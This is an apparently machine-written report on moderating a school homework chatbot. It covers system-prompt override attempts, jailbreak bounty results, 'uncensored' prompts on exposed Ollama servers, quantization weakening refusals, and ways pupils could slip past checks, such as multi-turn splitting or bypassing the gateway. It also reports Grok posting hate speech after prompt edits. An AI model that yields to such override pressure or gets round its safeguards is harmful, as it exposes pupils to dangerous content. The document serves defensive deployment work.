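Pupils will also argue with the rules. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested five models that process both images and text, using direct attacks on the system prompt as well as messages that pushed against it with a personal excuse, a borrowed authority, a fictional persona or a claim of urgency. The models ranked differently when the user pushed back than they did on ordinary instruction-following tests. A company would therefore learn little from a general instruction-following score about how a model responds when a pupil writes that her teacher has approved the request.

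If a model keeps breaking a rule, switching to another model may not help. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested how well 12 recent models followed individual rules during programming tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, followed 85.9% of the rules that applied, and the models largely had trouble with the same rules. Programming is very different from tutoring, but the result suggests that it is worth rewording a troublesome rule, or enforcing it in software, before paying for a different model.

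### What the gpt-oss conflict scores measure

OpenAI published tests of how its gpt-oss models, which the homework company could run itself, respond when a user's message conflicts with a higher-ranking one. In the test most relevant to the company, the developer message forbids the model to write a certain phrase, such as "access granted", and user messages try to trick the model into writing it. The larger model scored 0.909, meaning the trick worked about one time in eleven, and the smaller model scored 0.661, meaning it worked about one time in three.

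The test measures whether users can overturn a short, unmistakable rule when they try. Most pupils aren't trying, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. However, anyone can tell whether a reply contains "access granted", while the company's ban on sexual content requires judgement in borderline cases. A good score shows that the model tends to follow the developer's instruction under pressure, but not that it would interpret a moderation policy correctly.

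The smaller model's score rose to 0.793 when the same kind of rule was in the system message, which outranks the developer message. A company that runs gpt-oss on its own server controls both messages, so it could try putting its most important bans in the system message. Both models were better at keeping a password secret than at withholding a phrase, scoring 1.000 and 0.946 when the password was in the developer message. Further training the smaller model to label content reduced its score for phrases in the developer message from 0.661 to 0.439, and OpenAI doesn't know why. A company that fine-tunes its tutor should therefore retest whether it still obeys the system prompt and still refuses harmful requests.

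### Should moderation rules be in the prompt at all?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, advises against relying on system prompt instructions to prevent harmful content. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns deployers that a system prompt is not a secret and should not serve as a security control. Users can sometimes extract its text, and even if they can't, they can work out most of the restrictions from the model's replies to their messages. They can then write messages to try to get round those restrictions. OWASP recommends that systems outside the model detect and prevent harmful content, and that an independent system inspect the output. It adds that training a model to behave in a certain way can be effective but "is not a guarantee".

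Most of the entry concerns passwords, spending limits and user permissions, where a single failure can be disastrous and ordinary code can do the job perfectly. In moderation, neither the model nor an outside system can recognise harmful content perfectly, but the argument for an independent check still applies. If a pupil persuades the model to ignore its instructions, every rule in the prompt may fail together, while a separate check on the answer still runs.

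Developers can reply that the hierarchy is getting harder to overturn. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini a written safety policy in its system prompt and tested it on difficult conversations. Extra hierarchy training cut its unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness on those conversations. The team also offered 127 people cash bounties to break the model's rules. Participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, with about 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the retrained model, with more attempts. However, the retrained model did slightly worse in general chat comparisons.

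Developers are still improving the method. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) produces training examples from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs each instruction as a program to get the exact reply it calls for. Deployers of open-weight models can also do some of this work. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on examples built from real system prompts, and its score on their handwritten cases rose from 47% to 67%.

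These results weaken the claim that prompts are useless for moderation, but they don't refute OWASP's point about guarantees, since a determined person still beat the retrained model on more than one task in ten. Adding a monitor that checked each reply against the hierarchy gave the lowest rate in the experiment, 7.1%, and is close to what OWASP recommends. Adding more text instead, such as repeating the rules after the user's message, helped the original model. On the retrained model, such additions helped little relative to the ability lost, and some made it less reliable.

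OWASP's advice to deployers to avoid controlling behaviour through the prompt where possible goes too far for a product like this one. An outside check can catch an explicit story, but it can't make the tutor patient, or kind to a frightened pupil. The homework company should keep its instructions on tone, scope and supportive replies in the prompt. It should put the bans there too, because they prevent many violations, and also check the answers with something outside the model, perhaps a classifier given the same written policy.

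### Mistral's ready-made safety prompt

Mistral, a French model developer, once offered deployers an optional safety prompt. According to Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, adding `safe_prompt = True` to a request placed four sentences before the conversation. They began with "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and then asked for useful but secure answers, no harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content, and replies that promote fairness and positivity.

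This only added text, although in the code it looks like turning on a filter. The text was also generic, with no rules about teenagers, contraception or what to do when someone is in danger. An instruction to avoid negative content is a poor fit for a history lesson on genocide.

Mistral reported that, with the prompt on, its models declined every adversarial question in a set supplied by its community. It didn't report the number of questions or the results with the prompt off, so it's unclear how much the prompt's four sentences contributed. To show that the prompt didn't make the models refuse too much, Mistral printed two sensible answers to a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

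Mistral has since deprecated the option, though it still documents it. It now recommends its Custom Guardrails, which let a deployer choose moderation categories and thresholds in each request. Mistral cites greater control as the reason and doesn't claim that the old prompt failed. The old prompt was four sentences of general encouragement, so a deployer could adjust it only by changing the wording.

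### Grok and the need for change control

Because a prompt edit is quick and affects every conversation, it can loosen moderation as easily as tighten it. Some people loosen moderation deliberately with "uncensored" prompt templates. Prompt edits also loosened moderation in 2025 on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, in ways that xAI disowned.

In February, users found that Grok's instructions kept it from naming Musk when they asked who spread misinformation, according to PolitiFact. xAI blamed an unauthorised change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's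 review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok was posting hate speech. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had given it new public instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). But in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI attributed the posts to an update that had unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

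xAI then ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced its findings on his blog (Willison (2025) is the entry for 12 July). One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which a careful reviewer might have questioned. But xAI also blamed an instruction to match the tone and context of the post, and another to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Neither mentions any forbidden subject. On a network where some posts are hateful, matching the tone of a post can mean joining in.

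This is a company's account of its own failure, and outsiders can't check how much each line contributed. A *New York Times* test supports the broader claim that the prompt mattered. According to The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, and the answers changed with the prompt. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but took a position under the July one.

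xAI also used prompts for repairs. Soon after it released Grok 4 that July, users noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, and said that "a fix to the underlying model" was on its way, according to The Decoder (2025). Used like this, a prompt can limit the damage within hours while the developer works on the cause.

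The homework company is much smaller, but one employee with access to its prompt could do the same kind of damage. Requiring a second person to approve each edit would guard against what happened in May. It might not have prevented the July failure, because old instructions came back through an update and some of them looked harmless. To catch that, the company has to examine the complete text that reaches the model before every release. It also has to run a fixed set of test conversations against that text, including some on subjects the edit doesn't mention. It should also store the prompt's version number with each conversation. If a bad edit goes live for 16 hours, the company can restore the previous version and find every pupil who received an answer under the faulty one.

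## Does the serving software or the hosting platform moderate content?

The homework company could run gpt-oss on its own server or pay a platform such as Google's to host a model. A self-hosted inference server does not check what the model writes. A hosting platform may, but its default settings can fail to block most of what a school would want blocked. In both cases, the software between the pupil and the model has settings with labels like "security" and "safety", so the company might assume that the model's output is checked when it isn't.

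### What an inference server does

Inference servers are designed to generate as many replies as possible on expensive hardware. While the model writes a reply, the server picks each token according to the deployer's sampling settings. It also saves the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

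If thirty pupils write at once, the server combines their requests into a batch, because a graphics processor processes requests much more efficiently together than one at a time. A new request can join the batch whenever another finishes. The server also handles streaming.

Traefik, which makes gateway software, says vLLM offers deployers efficient memory use, batching, the ability to split a model across several processors, and support for compressed models. These features save time or memory. They don't check what the text says, so the server processes a description of a suicide method the same way as any other text.

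### Who may use the model, and how much

Much of vLLM's *Security*, the maintainers' long guide to protecting the software, concerns the network. Machines running vLLM together exchange unencrypted messages and accept connections without checking where they come from, so the guide tells deployers to put them on an isolated network. The deployer can also require an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. The guide warns against relying on the key alone, since it doesn't cover every route into the server, and recommends a reverse proxy, a program in front of the server that passes on only the kinds of request the deployer has listed.

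Other protections limit how many resources one user can consume. By default, a user can ask for up to 16,384 alternative answers in a single request, and the guide suggests lowering this limit to perhaps 64 or 128 for a public service. vLLM rejects audio files over 25MB. The deployer can also list the websites from which the server may fetch images and other media, so that a user's link can't make the server open a page on the company's private network. Tools such as web search and code execution stay off until the deployer enables them.

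Even if all of these controls worked as designed, a pupil with a valid account could send the model a short request for a list of suicide methods. The company could follow all of this advice and truthfully tell schools that its server was secure, without having done anything about self-harm or sexual content.

Access control still matters to moderation because other controls depend on it. Someone who can connect directly to the inference server can bypass the gateway's checks and leave out the company's system prompt. Someone with administrative access could also replace the model's weights.

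### Public servers with no one in charge

Many people run models without even these access controls. For *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, SentinelLABS worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to look for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

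At least 201 hosts, or roughly one in 870, ran standard "uncensored" prompts, which explicitly remove safety guardrails. The true number is probably higher because the researchers could see only the prompts that a host's interface revealed. Ollama loads these prompts the same way it would load the homework company's rules.

The scans recorded how people had configured their servers, not what users asked or what the models answered, so they can't show how often these servers produced harmful content. The servers also have less oversight than a hosted platform, where the provider can watch for abuse and close an account. Nobody has that power over an Ollama server in someone's home, and the researchers often couldn't tell who owned one.

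In the study, 72% of the model formats observed were 4-bit, so most of these servers ran compressed copies of the models that developers had released.

### Compressed copies and refusals

Compressing a model in this way is called quantization. Developers often release parameters as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy rounds each parameter to one of sixteen values, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. The copy usually keeps the original's name, although *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that its numerical behaviour is different. The homework company could therefore read one model's safety scores and run a different model under the same name.

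Rounding alters the parameters that produce refusals along with all the others, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), an audit of compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, reports the most alarming results. In 7 of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved. In the worst case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the score for text quality rose by 8 points, so a company that checked only whether its compressed tutor still explained fractions well would have approved it.

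*Jagged Robustness* (2026) similarly found that a 4-bit model fulfilled more harmful requests, and that this increase was independent of any change in how well it followed instructions.

Other measured effects are close to zero. In the same audit by Kadadekar, a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M changed refusals by at most 2.7 points when a language model judged the replies, though one of the six copies in that format failed the audit's wider safety screen. SentinelLABS found this format on 48% of the hosts it studied. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), people rated the safety of a Llama model's answers, and one 4-bit copy scored less than 0.5% below the original, while a 2-bit copy did worse.

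Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count refusals. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters. They first used a common method, searching the start of each reply for stock refusal phrases. This missed refusals from one model family because its replies contained curly apostrophes and the phrase list contained straight ones. After correcting the search, they found that 4-bit compression reduced refusals by 4.7 points on average. But a small model can fail to refuse and still write nothing harmful. After calibrating their measurements against labels from two human annotators, they estimated that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. That estimate is also uncertain because the annotators often disagreed with each other.

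Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their own 4-bit copies and found that safety behaviour changed in opposite directions in two of them. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round safety training, while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the other direction, but only in a test that supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. An automatic judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's continuations and 24.2% of the copy's. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

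Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Let $W$ be the original parameters and $E$ the rounding error, so that the 4-bit copy is $W + E$. Kaya built a series of models of the form

$$W + aE$$

with $a$ set to $-1$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $1$ and $2$, and others in which random noise or a shuffled version of $E$ replaced the real error. The random versions moved refusals up or down, but their average effect was close to zero. With the real error, the change in behaviour grew almost in proportion to $a$, and the estimate switched direction when $a$ was negative. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding in each copy. Two copies of one model at the same number of bits can differ, which would explain why audits have reached different conclusions.

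An ordinary quality check can miss such a change. With half the rounding error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text hardly changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Kaya recommends using 8-bit copies where memory allows, because none of those in the study significantly changed the rate of harmful answers. Kaya also recommends testing any 4-bit copy against its original.

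That test needs hundreds of prompts. In one experiment, even the 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, though changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. If the company tried five requests on each version and one answer changed, it would learn almost nothing. Most of these studies also used models much smaller than gpt-oss-20b, so the company can't assume their figures apply to its own model.

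A server can also compress its key-value cache to fit more conversations into memory. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), one model refused 72.8% of harmful requests normally, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. Another model's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% with a 4-bit cache, but it answered about a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, so it must also have refused some that it had previously answered.

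### Sampling, templates and adapters

The sampling setting that matters most for refusals is temperature. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the server converts the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At zero, the server simply takes the highest-scoring token every time.

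Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request with five random seeds at each temperature. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At a temperature of zero, an average of 7.8% of requests received different labels on different runs, partly because the labelling was inconsistent, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0.

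Higher temperatures made the models less consistent but not clearly more harmful, and full compliance was least common at 1.0. Responses to self-harm requests were among the most stable, although there were only 15 such requests, while responses to requests for copyrighted text varied widely. Abbas and colleagues report that Prasad and Pal (2026) found that temperature affected safety more than standard 4-bit compression did. Extreme settings are riskier. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a temperature of 2.0 weakened the internal signals associated with refusal in the first few tokens of a reply.

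The company may not know which temperature it is using. When a program doesn't specify one, the server's default applies, as *V³AST-Bench* (2026) notes about the coding tools it tested. The default was 1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a hosted model in that benchmark. A developer might test the tutor in a script that sets the temperature to zero, then release a product that leaves it unset. Pupils would get more variable answers than the developer saw in testing.

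Batching could in principle also affect moderation, because the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic behind a pupil's answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that it rarely did in a test of three small models. Automatic scoring flagged 63 cases, and manual review confirmed 17 of them as real changes in behaviour. That implies a rate of about 0.16%, low enough that the homework company can reasonably address other risks first.

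The chat template may affect whether a model refuses, although there is less evidence for this. Safety training usually presents the model with a harmful request followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model learns to begin a refusal there. If the deployer supplies a template with different markers, the model may not respond in the same way. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that models tie their refusals to these markers.

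Attempts to restore refusals in models fine-tuned to be harmful provide indirect support. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that, after one such repair on Llama 2, 3.1% of attacks still succeeded when the repair used the same template as the harmful fine-tuning, compared with 46.3% when it used a different one. This was a test of repair methods, so it doesn't show what would happen if the homework company changed the template on a model that hadn't been made harmful. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the template that comes with the model, and to rerun the safety tests if the company has to change it.

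Adapters alter the model more directly. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model. The company could fine-tune one on tutoring conversations and load it into vLLM, but this could weaken refusals, as any other fine-tuning could. vLLM can also load adapters while it is running, but only if the deployer turns this feature on. Its documentation warns against doing so on a server that untrusted users can reach.

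On a hosted service, the provider makes most of these choices. It might replace the model behind a name, or change the model's precision to save money, and the company's code would still run without errors. The company would notice only if it regularly repeated a fixed set of test conversations. It can reduce the risk by requesting a specific model version where the host offers one, and by recording the model and system prompt versions with each conversation.

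### What Gemini blocks by default

Unlike an inference server, a hosted platform may come with content filters, as Google's does for Gemini. These are useful to a small company because they still apply if a pupil persuades the model to ignore its system prompt, they need no extra hardware, and a developer can turn one on with a few lines of code.

But Google turns the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. These filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and the Gemini API adds one for jailbreaks. If the homework company connected its product to Gemini and kept the default settings, only the model's training and the company's system prompt could stop the model from writing an erotic story about adults for a pupil.

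According to Google, the protections that no deployer can switch off cover child safety and other severe harms, such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. A salesperson could accurately tell a school that the product has built-in protections nobody can turn off. The school might well assume these cover sexual content and self-harm instructions, but Google puts both in the adjustable categories.

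A deployer that turns on a filter can choose among three levels of strictness. On the Gemini API, the filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The most permissive setting blocks only text rated high, the next also blocks medium, and the strictest blocks low, medium and high.

A high probability means that the text probably belongs in a category, not that it would do much damage. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might get a higher probability than one about a robot slashing someone, even though most people would consider the slashing more severe. A filter can therefore block a mild insult but let through an ambiguous message about something much worse. Blocking only text rated "high" would be a poor choice for the homework policy, where rare and serious cases matter most.

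The company also needs to decide what the pupil will see when a filter blocks a request or an answer, because the Gemini API then returns an error code in place of the text. If the pupil has just mentioned suicide, an error message would be a terrible reply, so the product has to detect the code and respond with something supportive.

### One model on two hosts

Google offers Gemini through the Gemini API, which is simpler, and through Google Cloud, which is aimed at larger organisations. Both leave the adjustable filters off by default for current models, but the filters work differently on each service once a deployer turns them on.

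Google Cloud's filters also score each text for severity, according to its *Safety and content filters*. By default, a filter that the deployer sets up in code blocks a text if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. If the deployer sets the threshold in Google Cloud's web console instead, the filter uses only the probability score. The last column of this table shows what each method implies for a text with a low probability score but a high severity score.

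| Route to Gemini | Adjustable filters by default | Basis for blocking, once on | Low probability, high severity, filter set to block only "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Off | Probability | Allowed |
| Google Cloud, set in code | Off | Probability or severity | Blocked |
| Google Cloud, set in the web console | Off | Probability | Allowed |

This difference could easily affect the homework chatbot. Google gives medical and historical discussions that mention violence as examples of text with low probability and high severity. With the same model and filter setting, an answer about the Rwandan genocide might therefore reach a pupil through the Gemini API but be blocked on Google Cloud. A teacher who saw this would probably say that the model had refused, even though it had produced an answer.

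Google Cloud's documentation is also inconsistent about the default filter setting. The main text lists "off" for current models, but the notes to one code sample still list "block medium and above." The safest course is to set every category explicitly and then send a few test messages that the filter should block.

Google Cloud doesn't update the filters for a model version it has already released, though it may change them for a later version. A deployer's tests of the filters therefore remain valid as long as the deployer stays on the same version. However, an upgrade can change both the filters and the model. If the chatbot blocks more questions about contraception after an upgrade, the deployer will need the filter's ratings to find out whether the filters or the model caused the change.

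A deployer can't infer from this what other hosts do. Before moving to Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or OpenAI, it would have to find out which filters that service runs by default, whether they cover both requests and answers, which ones the deployer can adjust, and what the deployer's product receives when a filter blocks something. It should check the documentation for the exact service and model version, since even Google's own services differ.

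Hosts of open-weight models can differ in the model they run as well as in their filters. Two providers might offer a model under the same developer's name while one runs it at 16 bits and the other at 4, with different templates and default temperatures. *DiFR* (2025) develops ways to detect when a provider's output doesn't match its advertised configuration, and tests them on deliberately introduced faults such as 4-bit weights, a compressed cache and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A small company is unlikely to run such an analysis, but it can ask each host it is considering what precision it uses and run the same safety tests on all of them.

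### Making a check unavoidable

Serving software doesn't judge content, but the company can set it up so that every message must pass through a check that does. The natural place for the check is the gateway, because it handles both the pupil's message and the model's answer. If the check is in the web app instead, a new mobile app might not have it. A check in the gateway applies to both apps, as long as neither can reach the model any other way.

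Traefik documents a typical arrangement in which IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, runs on its own server. The gateway sends each incoming message to the guard model with an instruction naming the risk to look for, such as "harm". If the guard model's reply contains "yes", the gateway rejects the message and the main model never receives it. The gateway can also check the main model's answer the same way, with the earlier conversation as context. Traefik expects each check for harm to add 100 to 200 milliseconds on a suitable graphics processor. Without one, the guard model takes 2 to 5 seconds. These are the vendor's own estimates, and they don't measure how often the guard model is right.

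The deployer also decides how much of the conversation a check covers. API7's *Implement Prompt Guardrails*, which documents another gateway, describes a check for forbidden patterns that can examine either the latest message or the whole conversation. If it examines only the latest message, a pupil could get past it by spreading a forbidden request over several turns.

A gateway can also set some of the serving options. Traefik's example configuration sets the main model and prevents the calling program from choosing another, but lets it override settings such as temperature. The homework company could lock both the model and these settings, so that leaving a line out of a new app's code wouldn't change how the tutor behaves.

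A misconfigured check can run on every message without ever blocking one. In Traefik's customisable version of the check, the deployer writes the full request to the guard model. If the deployer leaves out the instruction that names the risk, Granite Guardian returns "no" for every message. The gateway's configuration would still list a harm check, and the logs would show it running. The deployer can catch this by regularly sending test messages that the check should block.

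The company then has to block any route to the model that bypasses the gateway. Its firewall should let the inference server accept connections only from the gateway, and with a hosted model, only the gateway should hold the API key. Staff also need to go through the gateway, because a developer who opens a direct connection to fix a bug can easily leave it open. The company should decide in advance whether the gateway will stop the chat or let messages through unchecked if the guard model crashes. To test the setup, someone can try to connect directly to the inference server from a pupil's laptop, which should fail.

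## How do separate safety classifiers work, and what do they miss?

Checking every message helps only if the check recognises what the company wants to stop. The check is usually a safety classifier. The company can replace it without retraining the tutor, and software can count its labels. But violations are rare in most products, so even a fairly accurate classifier can raise ten false alarms for each violation it catches.

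### From a message to a decision

The developer of a classifier first decides on its categories. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has nine, including sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and copyright violation. The developer then gathers example texts, labels them and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The trained classifier gives each new text a label or a set of scores. The gateway compares each score with the deployer's threshold and takes the action the deployer has chosen.

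A word list takes little compute and predictably catches a particular slur or web address, but it ignores context. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, contrast "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?" Their small classifier, which has at most 304 million parameters, uses the words around "kill" to tell such prompts apart. It also highlights the words that explain its decision, which could help staff review a flag.

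*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes another small classifier, for Polish text. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, and the model learned to predict the share of volunteers who would put a text in each of five categories. A message might score 0.66 for hate and 0.02 for self-harm. Because each category has its own score, a deployer could set a low threshold for self-harm and a higher one for swearing.

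Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and the main version of Qwen3Guard are language models further trained to label text. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard receives instructions, the list of categories, the conversation and the required output format. It then writes a text verdict of "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", followed by a category and, if it is labeling an answer, whether that answer was a refusal. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of Arabic language models, used pattern matching to extract these labels. If a guard model's output doesn't fit the pattern, the deployer's code needs a rule for what to do with the message.

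With a guard model like this, the deployer can set a threshold on the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe". Qwen3Guard also offers a simpler choice between a strict mode, which treats text labeled "controversial" as a violation, and a loose mode, which allows it.

Changing a classifier's threshold trades false flags against missed harmful text. The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too much text about crime, so Wróbel and colleagues corrected a threshold and changed nothing else. On 3,000 real prompts, the smaller model's flags were then correct 78% of the time, up from 67%, but it caught only 56% of a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, down from 70%.

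### Probes inside the answering model

A guard model has to process the conversation again, which costs time and money. A probe avoids most of that cost by reusing work that the answering model has already done. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe turns these into a score:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

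A probe depends on the internals of one model. The homework company could train one for its own copy of gpt-oss, but would have to train another if it changed models. With a hosted model, it could use a probe only if the provider offered one.

Probes also raise false alarms. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a classifier that follows activity through a model's layers, and reported that it flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average. That average includes sets of maths and coding problems on which it raised no false alarms. On a set of general instructions, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on which model was answering. A homework tutor receives both kinds of request, so the average is a poor estimate of how often the classifier would interrupt an English lesson.

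### Checking the question and checking the answer

An input check examines the pupil's message and perhaps the earlier conversation. It can block a forbidden request before the model starts to answer. It is also the natural place to detect that a pupil is at risk, since the tutor's reply to the *Romeo and Juliet* message might discuss only Act 5. But it can't predict the model's reply. The model may refuse a harmful request without the check, or give a harmful answer to an innocent one.

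Only an output check can establish what the model wrote. It also has to receive the question, because "Yes, that would be enough" is harmless after a question about revision and dangerous after a question about an overdose.

Answers also seem harder to judge than questions. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. The models averaged 76 on users' prompts, 71 on final answers and 66 on the reasoning that some models write before answering. A company that shows pupils the tutor's reasoning would therefore be relying on its classifier to judge the kind of text on which classifiers do worst.

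### What streaming costs

Many guard models need a complete answer before they can label it. If the tutor writes 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds, and a pupil who would normally start reading at once has to wait. The company could instead check and release the answer one sentence at a time. This shortens the wait, but the pupil may have already read the opening before a later sentence shows that the answer is unsafe.

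Some classifiers score an answer while the model is still generating it. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that labels the text after every token, and its developers report a modest loss of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a classifier to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer would be harmful. When the score crosses the threshold, the software stops the stream.

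One mistaken score can therefore cut off a good explanation halfway. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single unusual token wouldn't stop an answer. The averaging also delays detection, because a real violation has to continue for a few words before the average rises.

The surrounding software can also fail even when the classifier is right. During Anthropic's tests of the system that Sharma and colleagues describe, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, about a paragraph, after the classifier flagged the answer. The homework company can check for this kind of error by sending a test message that should trigger a flag and recording what reaches the pupil's screen.

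For a homework product, a few seconds' delay is probably acceptable, and holding back the whole answer until it has been checked gives the best protection. If pupils find the wait annoying, the company could stream answers only when the input check gives the question a very low risk score.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose pupils send the tutor 1,000,000 messages, and 1,000 of them violate the policy. The classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages. It therefore catches 900 violations, misses 100, and wrongly flags 9,990 acceptable messages. About 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct, because acceptable messages far outnumber violations.

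| False-alarm rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | about 100 | 90% |

In general, if a share $b$ of messages are violations, the classifier catches a share $r$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}.$$

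When violations are rare, the share of correct flags depends mostly on how $f$ compares with $b$. If a classifier caught every violation but wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, the company would need a false-alarm rate slightly below the rate of violations.

The figures are worse for suicide risk. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, the same classifier would raise about 22 false alarms for every real case it caught. A school's safeguarding lead who received all these alerts would soon stop reading them carefully.

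This problem does not show up in published tests because they contain so many violations. If half of a test set were violations, 99% of the flags from the classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. In TRACE, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. A classifier can score well on such a test even if nearly all of its flags would be wrong in a school.

Wróbel and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons on ordinary traffic, using 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that people had sent to Polish language models. Human annotators judged every flagged prompt by the categories of the classifier that had flagged it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 10.8% of the prompts and was right about 13.6% of those. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 19.4% and was right about 11.4% of those. Bielik Guard flagged 2.8% and was right about 77.7% of those.

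The team was testing its own product. Nobody reviewed the prompts that every classifier had passed, so the comparison doesn't show how many violations each one missed. A classifier can make its flags more reliable by flagging only the most obvious cases. Still, the result for Llama Guard is close to the worked example. If a deployer had installed it for Polish users at its default setting, most of the messages it blocked would have been acceptable.

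### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented case for classifiers comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it banned help with purifying restricted chemicals but allowed explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model used the list to generate example questions and answers, and the team added translations, paraphrases and known evasion methods. They then trained one classifier on questions and another on answers.

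An early version achieved strong protection by blocking too much. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts to bypass it, no one found a method that reliably got detailed answers to all of the test questions, but the system would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. To fix this, the team greatly expanded the list of allowed content, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training examples more.

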